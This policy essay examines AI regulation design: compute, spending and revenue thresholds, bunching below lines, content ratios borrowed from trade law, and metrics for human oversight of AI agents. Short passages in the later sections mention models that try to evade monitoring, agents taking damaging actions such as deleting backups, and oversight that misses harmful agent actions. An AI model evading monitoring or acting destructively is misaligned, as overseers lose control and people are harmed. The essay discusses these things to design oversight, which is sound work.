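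Reinforcement learning has weakened the link further. Earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times more pretraining compute than the last, but GPT-5, released in 2025, used less than its predecessor, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its index of capabilities began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Developers turned to reinforcement learning and "reasoning" models at roughly the same time, though the timing alone doesn't prove that this caused the acceleration.

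A model's abilities also depend on how much compute it uses for each answer. Training compute is fixed when a model is released, but a customer can then get better results from the same model by using, say, ten times as much compute per answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They also ask why dozens of small models working together should count as less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

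They raise two harder cases for the future. If a model keeps learning after release, counting everything it does as training would eventually put almost any popular model over the threshold. And if a covered model invents a much more efficient design, its developer could use that design to train a successor that is more capable but not covered.

### What Anthropic's disclosure means for a line at 10^26

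On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. The figure appeared alongside the company's training data in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, adds in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) that many of the models used far less. Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier of AI when they came out.

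Under a law like California's, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. Its developer doesn't have to produce the report required for a new frontier model, or report incidents involving it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

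SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic, because training a single model above the 10^26 threshold makes a company a frontier developer, and "most" implies that some of Anthropic's models were above it. But an equally efficient rival that had never trained a model above the threshold would have no obligations under the law, even with billions in revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test.

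The disclosure also doesn't show that other developers' models are below California's threshold, or how many Claude models are below the EU's lower one. A model between the two thresholds is subject to the EU's rules but not to California's model-level duties. The European Commission can also extend the EU's rules to capable models under 10^25 by designating them individually, using criteria that include test results and the number of business users. California has no such power, although its technology department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

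Anthropic says its models were small because its methods had improved, which would have happened regardless of the statute. Nothing suggests that it kept them small to avoid regulation. The company now wants the threshold for large developers lowered to 10^25, and McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

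David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, would burden small companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that Anthropic's draft bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times higher. That comparison is misleading because, by Anthropic's figures, some leading models evidently used less than a tenth of that. His worry about small companies is more serious, because a well-funded start-up could afford the $14 million for a run of 10^25, and the price will fall. Whether the proposal would cover that start-up depends on its definition of a large developer.

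### How a fixed line comes to cover too many

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year over the past decade, so a threshold that only frontier models exceed one year is exceeded by ordinary models a few years later. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed different thresholds. They projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 per cent would go to training models for release, and divided this between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They repeated the calculation with many different values for the uncertain inputs.

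| Models released by the end of 2028 | Median forecast | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45–148 |

When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, Epoch AI's data showed about 30 publicly available models above the lower threshold and two above the higher one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Growth at a constant percentage rate between those figures would give about 120 at the start of 2029, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but within their range.

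Neither forecast counts exactly the models that a law would cover. The EU's rules, for example, may not apply to image generators and don't apply to models available only in China. But a company that heavily modifies someone else's model can take on duties of its own, and the forecasts leave such models out. Both forecasts also rely on outsiders' estimates of training compute. Anthropic says outsiders have usually overestimated the compute used to train its models. If that is true of other companies, the number of models above the thresholds will grow more slowly than the forecasts suggest.

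The number of companies matters more than the number of models if most duties fall on the company. Twenty developers could release 165 models between them, and a regulator might cope easily with 20 safety frameworks but not with 165 model reviews.

A fixed compute threshold can both catch too many models and miss capable ones. As budgets grow, more companies train models above the threshold, and as methods improve, models below it can gain abilities that used to take more compute. The drafter therefore has to decide what the threshold is for. If it is meant to catch a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it needs to come down over time. It needs to go up if the aim is to cover whoever is at the frontier, where nobody yet knows what the models can do. The FRONTIER Act reportedly lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, which suits only the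 second purpose.

US limits on computer exports are only an analogy, but they show what it takes to keep raising a threshold. The limit rose more than 400-fold, from 195 million operations a second in 1991 to the 85 billion that President Clinton announced in January 2001. On average it doubled nearly every year, though the increases came in jumps. The government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, and in 1996 set different limits for different groups of countries and for civilian and military buyers. In 1997 Congress required a 180-day wait before certain increases could take effect, which it later cut to 60 days. With the computing power used to train AI growing 4.5-fold a year, the largest training run would roughly double during a 180-day wait, and a threshold meant to keep pace with the frontier would need to rise tenfold every 18 months.

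A threshold set relative to the largest training run to date would rise automatically as runs grow. Kumar and Manning consider one that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. But a developer couldn't know whether it was covered without knowing the size of its rivals' runs, which they usually keep secret, so the regulator would have to collect the figures and publish the threshold in advance. A model could also drop out of coverage without becoming any safer, because another company had trained a bigger one.

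Efficient developers would escape a relative threshold too. If Sacks is right that the largest training runs use around 10^27 FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would now be around 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be below it. A relative threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models get the most expensive reviews, but a law also needs a lower, fixed threshold for abilities that remain dangerous after frontier models have advanced beyond them.

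### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating large developers directly. Their sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending allows the statute to cover a new company that spends heavily in its first year. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration and suggest that a legislature could count only spending on compute.

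The argument for setting thresholds by developer rather than by model relies partly on the harms a law should prevent. A spy who steals a valuable training method, or an employee who sabotages a security system, may never touch a model above the threshold. A developer may also use several smaller models together, or use a model internally that it never sells. American law already bases the duties of many banks and insurers on the size of the institution, because their products change quickly and one weak procedure can affect all of them. Drug regulators can approve products one at a time because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

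A spending test should also need fewer updates, since the list of companies that spend billions on AI changes more slowly than the models do. And it is hard to game by small adjustments, because a company that spends $8 billion a year can't get below $1 billion through bookkeeping.

Companies near the threshold, though, raise the same accounting problems as the safety share. A company at $1.1 billion could classify some of its research as product development, or move it to an affiliate. The FRONTIER Act addresses both by including affiliates' spending and by applying its definition whether a company records a cost as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. The 36-month period also makes it harder to get under the threshold by delaying a purchase from December to January.

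The larger weakness is that a developer can be dangerous without spending much. A company like DeepSeek, whose final training run for V3 cost less than $6 million, could plausibly spend less than $1 billion even counting its other research. A spending test set high enough to spare start-ups will miss some capable developers.

Revenue is a worse measure of a developer's size than spending. Several laws use revenue, probably because companies already report it, but an AI laboratory can raise billions from investors and train very large models before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence had a reported valuation of $32 billion in 2025 and no product. *The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, made coverage depend on revenue, so a laboratory like that could have trained frontier models without being covered.

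Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors closed most of this gap. The base tier has no revenue test, so transparency and incident-reporting duties begin when a developer starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The sponsors also added development spending to the tests for the two higher tiers. But if a company must meet both the revenue and spending figures, a laboratory with no sales stays in the base tier however much it spends. Requiring either figure instead of both would close the rest of the gap. California has the same problem, because a developer with no revenue can't be a large frontier developer there and so doesn't have to publish a safety framework.

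### "Either" and "both"

The choice between "and" and "or" also determines how easily a company can avoid a rule. Suppose getting below one threshold would cost a company *a* and getting below the other would cost it *b*. If the rule covers only companies above both thresholds, the company can avoid it by getting below either one, so avoidance costs the smaller of *a* and *b*. If the rule covers companies above either threshold, the company must get below both, which costs *a* + *b*, assuming the two steps are independent.

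Nvidia's A800 chip is an example of the first case. The American export rule of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the A100's data rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second without changing its processing speed. The A800 complied with the rule and was nearly as useful for many purposes. Nvidia made the H800 by modifying a newer chip in the same way, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-rate condition, so slowing a chip's data exchange no longer exempted it. The department also limited performance for a given area of chip, so that a company couldn't get round the rule by selling more, smaller chips.

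Legislators still have a good reason to combine a compute threshold with a second condition. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, originally relied on compute alone, and critics pointed out that 10^26 operations would become cheap. Its sponsors then added a condition that training must have cost more than $100 million. This would have spared future start-ups, but as prices fell it would also have exempted some models just as capable as those the bill initially covered.

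The four developers in this table are invented, and show how much the choice matters.

| Developer | Over 10^26 FLOP | Spends over $1 billion a year | Either | Both | Over 10^26 FLOP and revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company: 6 × 10^25 FLOP, $8 billion spending, $15 billion revenue | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rich laboratory: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $3 billion spending, no revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
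| Start-up: 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $300 million spending, $20 million revenue | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Efficient newcomer: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $400 million spending, $200 million revenue | No | No | No | No | No |

The last column shows California's test for its heavier duties, which covers none of the four developers. The "Either" test covers three, including the start-up. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 and also requiring developers to meet the spending test would cover the established company and the rich laboratory but not the other two. That is probably close to what Anthropic has in mind. Only a 10^25 threshold with no size test, or a power to designate models individually, would cover the newcomer.

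For registration and incident reports, "either" is the better choice because these duties are light and a wrongly covered company loses little. For costly duties such as an annual audit, a drafter could require a developer to meet both the spending test and a low compute threshold. That would exclude companies that spend heavily on AI without training large models, and a developer would have to make its models much smaller to fall below the threshold.

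### Staying just under the line

Whichever test a law uses, some companies will arrange to stay just below its threshold. The best evidence is an analogy from French labour law, where the effect has been measured unusually well. French companies take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council and sharing profits. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French companies from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster at 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour for covered companies. They put the cost to the whole economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could adjust freely. Part of this cost arose because productive companies stayed small.

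Economists call this bunching, and they detect it in much the same way as the NHS inspectors found altered ambulance times. They fit a smooth curve to the numbers of companies further from the line, on both sides, and use it to predict how many would be close to the line without the rule. The excess just below it is

B = Σ (nⱼ − n̂ⱼ)

where nⱼ is the actual number of companies at each size j just below the line, and n̂ⱼ is the predicted number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the curve predicts 340 companies with 46 to 49 employees and there are 460. The excess is 120. If there are also about 120 fewer companies than predicted just above 50, the likeliest explanation is that companies which would have been slightly larger stayed below the line. The investigator should check for the same pattern at sizes with no legal significance, such as 40, in case people simply like round numbers.

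Bunching doesn't show whether companies stayed small or only said they did. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda, Flavien Moreau and Vladimir Pecheu (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, compared different official records of the same companies and attributed much of the bunching to under-reporting. The distinction matters for AI too, because a developer that avoids a rule by training a smaller and less capable model has reduced the risk a little, while one that leaves a training stage out of its total, or makes up the difference by having the model think longer when it is used, has not.

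Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to aim just below compute thresholds. Chip designers already do this with export limits. Nvidia designed its H20 to comply with the 2023 export rule, and the chip scored 2,368 on the government's performance measure, just below one of the rule's limits, 2,400.

There are too few AI models for the French method to work well. If one would normally expect three models in the band just below a line, six or more will appear there by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The EU's 30 per cent margin of error makes clustering even harder to detect, and developers don't have to report totals for models below the line. A law could require a one-page statement of the compute used for every model above, say, a third of the threshold. The regulator could then ask for the full calculation from any developer whose models kept finishing at 95 per cent of the threshold,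 without needing statistical proof.

Tiers reduce the reward for staying below any one line. Suppose the full set of duties costs $30 million a year. With a single line, a developer just below it saves that much by not growing. If the duties are instead split across three lines, adding $5 million, $10 million and $15 million in turn, the saving at the first line is only $5 million, which is unlikely to change a developer's plans for a $140 million training run. The French law attached many of its duties to a single threshold, which is probably one reason the pile-up was so large.

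The lightest duties may not need a threshold. In November 2026, California recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and stronger powers over the most dangerous models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A duty to report serious incidents could apply to every company, because it costs almost nothing for those that have none. The state also recommends requiring independent testing at every stage of development, but this would be far more expensive for a ten-person start-up, so the legislature would still have to set a threshold for it.

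## Using content ratios of the kind found in trade rules

Once a law defines which developers it covers, it must set their obligations, and one option is a ratio. Trade law has used ratios for decades. A free-trade agreement removes tariffs on goods made in its member countries, but most goods contain parts from many places, so the agreement needs a "rule of origin" to determine which goods count. Often a product qualifies if a minimum share of its value comes from the region. Governments have begun writing similar rules for AI hardware and cloud services. Some safety ratios, such as the share of an AI agent's actions that a person has checked, have the same structure. The trade cases are only an analogy for these safety ratios, but they are well documented.

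### Three formulas for one product

The build-down formula starts with the price and subtracts what came from outside:

RVC = (TV − VNM) / TV × 100

RVC is the regional value content, as a percentage. TV is the transaction value, the price the buyer pays, adjusted for shipping. VNM is the value of non-originating materials, or foreign inputs. The Government of Canada's *CCRFTA Rules of Origin Regulations* (2002), which implemented a trade agreement with Costa Rica, use this version of the formula.

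The build-up formula counts the local inputs directly:

RVC = VOM / TV × 100

VOM is the value of originating materials. Some agreements also let the producer add local labour, overheads and profit to the numerator.

The net-cost formula replaces the price with the producer's costs:

RVC = (NC − VNM) / NC × 100

The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) defines net cost (NC) as the total cost of making the product minus sales promotion, marketing, after-sales service, royalties, shipping, packing and some interest.

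Suppose a factory sells a machine for 100. The machine contains 60 of foreign inputs and 15 of local materials, and labour and overheads add 15, leaving a profit of 10. The buyer belongs to the same corporate group, so the group can set the price, a practice called transfer pricing. The group raises the price to 110 and changes nothing in the factory.

| Formula | Price of 100 | Price of 110 |
|---|---|---|
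| Build-down | 40% | 45.5% |
| Build-up, local materials only | 15% | 13.6% |
| Net cost | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If the agreement required 45 per cent under the build-down formula, the machine would now qualify. The extra 10 has only moved from one part of the group to another, and the group's main worry is how the tax authorities will view the transfer. To reach any threshold T, the group needs a price of VNM / (1 − T), which is about 109 for a threshold of 45 per cent.

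Raising the price doesn't improve the score under the net cost method, because it adds only to profit, which isn't in the formula. Net cost is also a smaller base than price, so the same product scores lower, and the required share is usually lower too. For some goods under NAFTA, the North American trade agreement of 1994, the US Code required 60 per cent by price but only 50 per cent by net cost. The same statute, as it stood in the US Code (2014), made net cost compulsory for cars, word-processing machines and many shoes.

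A corporate group can still game net cost by manipulating what it pays instead of what it charges. If a foreign affiliate sells the factory its 60 of inputs for 50, the net cost falls to 80 and the ratio rises from 33.3 to 37.5 per cent. The factory can also assign overheads from other products to this one. The Government of Canada's *CUSMA Rules of Origin Regulations* (2020), which cover NAFTA's successor, have one schedule on unacceptable prices and another on the reasonable allocation of costs. An AI version of the formula needs both kinds of rule, because AI developers often buy computing power from companies that own part of them.

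### Counting a part as wholly local

Besides price, a practice called "roll-up" can inflate a ratio. It lets a component that is three quarters local count as fully local in the next calculation. The United States has been in dispute with Mexico and Canada over roll-up since 2021.

The United States, Mexico and Canada replaced NAFTA in 2020 with the USMCA, which raised the required North American content of a car from 62.5 to 75 per cent. It also requires certain "core parts" to originate in the region separately. These are the engine, transmission, body and chassis, axles, suspension, steering and, if the car has one, the advanced battery. A carmaker may treat all of them as a single part, so an engine with too little regional content can still pass if the chassis has enough to make up the shortfall.

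The governments disagreed over how to count a core part that had passed the core-parts test. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2024), Mexico and Canada argued that the part's whole value should count towards the car's 75 per cent. They said all sides had agreed to this flexibility during the negotiations to help producers reach the higher figure. The United States argued that the core-parts test and the whole-car test were separate, so foreign materials inside a qualifying engine still counted as foreign in the whole-car test.

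For example, a car might have a net cost of $30,000, including $12,000 of core parts that are exactly 75 per cent North American. Those parts contain $3,000 of foreign materials, and the rest of the car contains another $6,000. On the American reading, all $9,000 counts as foreign, so the car is 70 per cent North American and fails. With roll-up, only the $6,000 counts, so the car is 80 per cent North American and passes.

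In December 2022, a dispute panel found the American reading inconsistent with the agreement, which allows no appeal. USTR's *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) nevertheless describes the dispute as unresolved in July 2026. According to the report, data from the panel proceedings, including confidential figures from carmakers, suggest that roll-up could reduce North American content per vehicle by 10 to 20 per cent. This is the losing side's estimate, though the low end matches the example. *Automotive Trade Risks Escalate as USMCA Review, Section 232 Tariffs and AD/CVD*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists reversing the ruling among Washington's aims for a revised treaty.

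The money at stake on each car used to be modest, because the ordinary American tariff on a car is 2.5 per cent, or $750 on a $30,000 import. In April 2025 the United States added a 25 per cent tariff on imported cars, but let importers of qualifying cars pay it only on the non-American content. If half of the $30,000 car is American, the importer owes $3,750 if the car qualifies and $8,250 if it doesn't, so a disagreement about how to calculate content can now be worth $4,500 a car.

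Roll-up spares a carmaker from having to trace the foreign content of every component back through its suppliers, but the error can grow at each stage of a supply chain. If every stage only just passes at 75 per cent, and all of its local content consists of components that also only just passed, real local content is 56 per cent after two stages and 42 per cent after three. A rule should therefore state whether a qualifying component counts in full or at its actual content. A sensible compromise is to use the actual figure for the few components that make up most of the value and allow roll-up for the rest.

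### When a stricter rule produces less local content

If a legislature raises the required ratio to offset the many ways of inflating it, the change can backfire even when every company reports honestly. *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin* (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2024) shows that stricter content rules at first increase regional sourcing and then, above some threshold, reduce it. The name comes from the Laffer curve in taxation, on which a high enough tax rate brings in less revenue.

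An earlier version, Head, Mayer and Melitz (2022), gives the example of a Canadian assembly plant that buys transmissions from Japan and, to satisfy the old rule, engines from North America. Under a stricter rule, it would have to buy North American transmissions too. If that costs more than the tariff, the company pays the tariff and no longer has a reason to buy North American engines.

In the model, complying multiplies a company's parts bill by

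C̃ = [χ^(1+1/θ) + δ(1 − χ)^(1+1/θ)] / Cᵤ

Here χ is the share of parts that the rule requires to come from the region, δ is the average cost of foreign parts relative to regional ones, and Cᵤ is what the parts would cost with no rule. A higher θ means that costs vary less from part to part. The company complies as long as C̃ is below τ, which is one plus the tariff rate.

With the paper's illustrative values of θ = 4 and a 10 per cent tariff, a company for which foreign and regional parts cost the same on average (δ = 1) buys half its parts in the region when there is no rule. A 75 per cent rule raises its parts bill by about 4 per cent, so it complies. A 90 per cent rule would raise the bill by about 11 per cent, which is more than the tariff, so the company pays the tariff and goes back to buying half. Real companies differ in how much they gain from foreign parts, so they stop complying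 at different points. As the rule tightens, total regional content declines gradually once the companies that stop complying cut more regional parts than the remaining companies add.

Head and colleagues fitted the model to data on North American cars. With assembly plants fixed in place, they find that the 75 per cent rule reduces employment in all three countries for cars, where the tariff was low. For trucks, which faced a 25 per cent American tariff, more companies comply and employment rises in Canada and Mexico. If companies can move their plants, the United States gains jobs, but Canada and Mexico lose more, and North American employment falls by about half a per cent. These estimates are sensitive to the modelling, since the 2022 version found a 1.2 per cent gain. Both versions have the hump-shaped curve, but where it peaks is uncertain. Consumers can be worse off well before the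 peak. *The Unintended Consequences of High Regional Content Requirements* (Head, Mayer and Melitz, 2023) finds losses in overall welfare at thresholds that still increase regional content.

Customs data are consistent with the mechanism. According to USTR, importers claimed duty-free treatment for 99.5 per cent of American vehicle imports from Canada and Mexico in 2019, measured by value. That share fell to 91.8 per cent by 2023, when the stricter rule was fully in force, then rose to 94.7 per cent in 2025, when failing to qualify became much more expensive. The pandemic disrupted supply chains in the same period, so the rule may not explain the whole decline. The rule also had some success. USTR cites a government model which estimates that, by the end of 2024, it had added about 5,400 jobs in American parts factories and eliminated about 300 in vehicle production.

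The best threshold also depends on who has to meet it. *Maximising domestic value-added in African exports* (Hoekman, Lippitsch and colleagues, 2024) estimated the rule that would add most to each African country's own production and found large differences between countries. The best threshold probably varies between AI developers too, since a smaller company might be unable to meet a ratio that a large one can meet by reorganising a department.

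For an AI rule, a required ratio set too high is most likely to backfire where a developer can opt out cheaply, by paying a small fine or doing without a government contract. Suppose a developer has outsiders run 40 per cent of its safety tests. A rule requiring 50 per cent might raise that figure, but one requiring 90 per cent, with the same fine for any shortfall, might persuade the developer to pay the fine and stop using outsiders. A penalty that grows with the shortfall would remove the incentive to drop them.

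### How thin-film panels undid India's solar rule

A company may not even need to pay a penalty if the rule leaves out a close substitute. India's National Solar Mission, launched in 2010, aimed to expand both solar power and domestic manufacturing. It required Indian-made equipment only for solar projects that used crystalline silicon panels, the most common type. It exempted thin-film panels, which use a much thinner layer of a different material.

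Developers switched to imported thin-film panels, which were cheaper than the silicon ones they would have had to buy in India. Foreign lenders also offered cheap finance. *Making Panels Where Sun Shines*, by the American environmental group NRDC, reports that thin film made up about 15 per cent of solar capacity worldwide, but exactly half of the capacity in the first batch of Indian projects and more than half in the second. Some people credited India's climate, which supposedly suits thin film, but NRDC thinks this mattered little.

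In 2013 an official said the government would close the loophole for thin-film panels in the next round of projects (pv magazine, *Thin film loophole to be closed in India*, 2013). By then developers had committed to the exempt panels, and *The effectiveness of domestic content criteria in India's Solar Mission* (2015) concluded that India's manufacturing base had become less competitive over time. The renewable energy ministry later had to decide how much of the manufacturing must take place in India. It ruled that a silicon cell made from an imported, part-processed wafer is not domestic, according to pv magazine. Thin-film panels can now qualify as domestic, and the ministry has confirmed that those from the American company First Solar's integrated factory in India do (MNRE, 2024).

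NAFTA's rule for cars had a comparable gap. Its negotiators listed the parts whose origin carmakers had to trace, and any part not on the list counted as North American wherever it came from. The list dated from the early 1990s, so as carmakers added newer kinds of parts, more and more foreign content counted as North American, until the USMCA abolished the provision. In both cases the drafters had defined coverage by the technology of the day. A rule on AI oversight should define coverage by what the software can do, because a rule that covered "agents" but exempted "automated workflows" would encourage the same switch.

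### Domestic chips and sovereign clouds

Some governments already apply content rules to AI infrastructure. Shanghai's 2024 action plan for AI computing set a goal that, by 2025, more than half of the computing chips in the city's new AI data centres would be domestic.

The effect of such a quota depends on the unit. A data centre with 1,000 foreign chips and 1,001 domestic chips that are each a tenth as fast is just over 50 per cent domestic by chip count, but only 9 per cent by computing power. If the domestic chips mostly sit idle, their share of the computing power used is lower still. Counting money would bring back transfer pricing, because a domestic affiliate could overcharge for its chips. Computing power used is the best of these units if the purpose is to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The rule must also define a domestic chip, since a company can design a processor in one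 country, have it made in another and add memory from a third.

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* of October 2025, written for buying its own cloud services, scores bidders on eight objectives and combines the scores in a weighted average. Supply chain counts for 20 per cent of the total, and legal and jurisdictional matters for 10 per cent. On the average alone, a provider wholly exposed to foreign court orders could score 90 per cent by doing perfectly on everything else. The Commission prevents this by also setting a minimum level for each objective and rejecting any bid that falls below one. A safety score that averages several kinds of precaution also needs a minimum for each, or a developer could make up for poor security with excellent documentation.

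### The share of an agent's actions that someone oversees

AI agents carry out tasks by running code, sending messages and using other software, often with little human involvement. An obvious compliance metric is the share of their actions that a person oversees. This resembles a content ratio, with human attention in place of local parts, but actions have no prices to add up, so someone has to decide what counts as a single action.

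A content ratio can change with how finely the work is divided into units. When Anthropic examined how people use AI agents for coding, it had an AI classifier list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. At those rates, in a session with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, people would make 15 of the 50, or 30 per cent. If the classifier grouped the same execution work into 10 larger decisions, and people still made 20 per cent of them, the human share would be 9 out of 20, or 45 per cent, even though nobody had worked differently.

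Counting actions equally also hides how much they differ in importance. An agent might take 1,000 actions in a day, of which 990 are harmless, such as opening a file, and 10 could do serious damage, such as deleting backups. A developer that reviewed all the harmless actions and none of the dangerous ones would report 99 per cent oversight, while one that reviewed only the dangerous ones would report 1 per cent. A rule that required 90 per cent would wrongly pass the first developer and fail the second.

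Weighting is the standard remedy:

weighted oversight = Σ wᵢoᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ weights action i by the harm it could do, and oᵢ is 1 if someone oversaw the action and 0 if not. If a dangerous action weighs 1,000 times as much as a harmless one, the careless developer's score falls from 99 to 9 per cent and the careful one's rises from 1 to 91. But weighting gives developers a reason to classify dangerous actions as harmless, or to have the agent split one large payment into a hundred small ones. It would be simpler to list the kinds of action that always need approval, define them by their combined effect over a period, and have reviewers check a random sample of everything else.

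A rule also has to define "oversees". A reviewer who approves an action every few seconds oversees them only nominally. To take invented rates, reviewers who look at 98 per cent of actions but catch 30 per cent of the harmful ones they see stop about 29 per cent of the harm, while reviewers who look at 60 per cent and catch 90 per cent stop 54 per cent. This assumes that harmful actions are no more likely than others to escape review. An inspector can estimate the catch rate by planting harmful actions in a test environment and counting how many the reviewers notice.

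Roll-up also occurs when AI systems supervise one another. Suppose a person checks 75 per cent of a supervising agent's decisions, and that agent checks 75 per cent of what the agents below it do. A developer that counts everything under a checked supervisor as overseen will report 75 per cent. But for only about 56 per cent of the lower agents' actions does the supervising agent make a decision that a person also checks, and no person looks directly at the actions themselves.

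Developers can't always supply the denominator, either. Anthropic says it has limited visibility into how its customers build their agents, and no reliable way to group separate requests to its models into sessions. A company in that position can't calculate what share of its customers' agent sessions had a human in charge. It can log what its own agents do inside the company, so an oversight ratio should cover those agents first.

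### The share of evaluations done by outsiders

A rule might also require that outsiders carry out, say, half of a developer's safety evaluations. This makes sense because a company has reasons to go easy on its own product, but the developer can comply by testing less. If outsiders run 15 of its 60 evaluations, the developer can raise their share from 25 to 50 per cent by cancelling 30 internal ones.

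The developer also decides which evaluations to hand over. It could give outsiders 15 cheap multiple-choice tests and keep five difficult ones for itself, including those that check whether a model will help with weapons or try to evade monitoring. Outsiders would then do 75 per cent of the evaluations without seeing the results that matter most. Measuring the share by spending wouldn't fix this, because the developer could use a version of transfer pricing. Suppose it spends $10 million on evaluation, including $4 million on an outside firm, for an outside share of 40 per cent. If it pays the firm $6 million for the same work, total spending rises to $12 million and the outside share to 50 per cent.

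Trade law offers a way to decide who counts as an outsider. Customs rules apply extra scrutiny to sales between related companies, and NAFTA required the net cost method where a producer sold mostly to its own affiliates. An AI rule could similarly treat an evaluator as internal if the developer owns part of it or provides most of its income. But few organisations can test advanced models well, and a strict income test might exclude some of the best, so it would be safer to start by making evaluators disclose where their money comes from.

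This requirement may work better as a list of evaluations than as a percentage. The rule could name the evaluations an outsider must perform before a model's release, such as tests for dangerous biological knowledge and for attempts to evade monitoring, and specify the access and time the outsider must have. The developer could then run more tests of its own without making its compliance look worse.

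## Setting limits on scores measured from the models

A rule can also set limits on a model's test scores, whoever runs the tests. It might forbid developers from training models above a certain level of capability, or from releasing models that score too low on safety. Developers then have an incentive to make a model look less capable than it is to meet the first limit, and safer than it is to meet the second.

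The fullest debate about a ceiling began on 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen.

### What loss measures

The developer gives the model text that it kept out of training, and notes the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is

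L = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th one. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as e^L. At a loss of 0.99 the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and at 0.76 among 2.1.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by Pachocki, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on the company's own code. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began solving open problems in mathematics that researchers had worked on for years. Pachocki argues that new abilities keep appearing as loss falls, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. He expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68. Developers should therefore agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they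 reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. One milestone would be a replacement for today's practice of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

Such a limit could start to matter very soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's released models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, its models would go from that level to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

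Loss can keep measuring improvement for longer than ordinary tests can. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, an exam for language models, from 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so honest scores can't rise much above 93 per cent, and developers have stopped reporting them. A legal limit based on MMLU scores would have been useless within a few years.

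Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties. Developers use different test data, so outsiders can't compare their figures. Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining, especially the step-by-step reasoning that made models far more capable without reducing their loss. Finally, text is always partly unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where that floor is. Close to it, a tiny improvement in loss could bring a large gain in ability.

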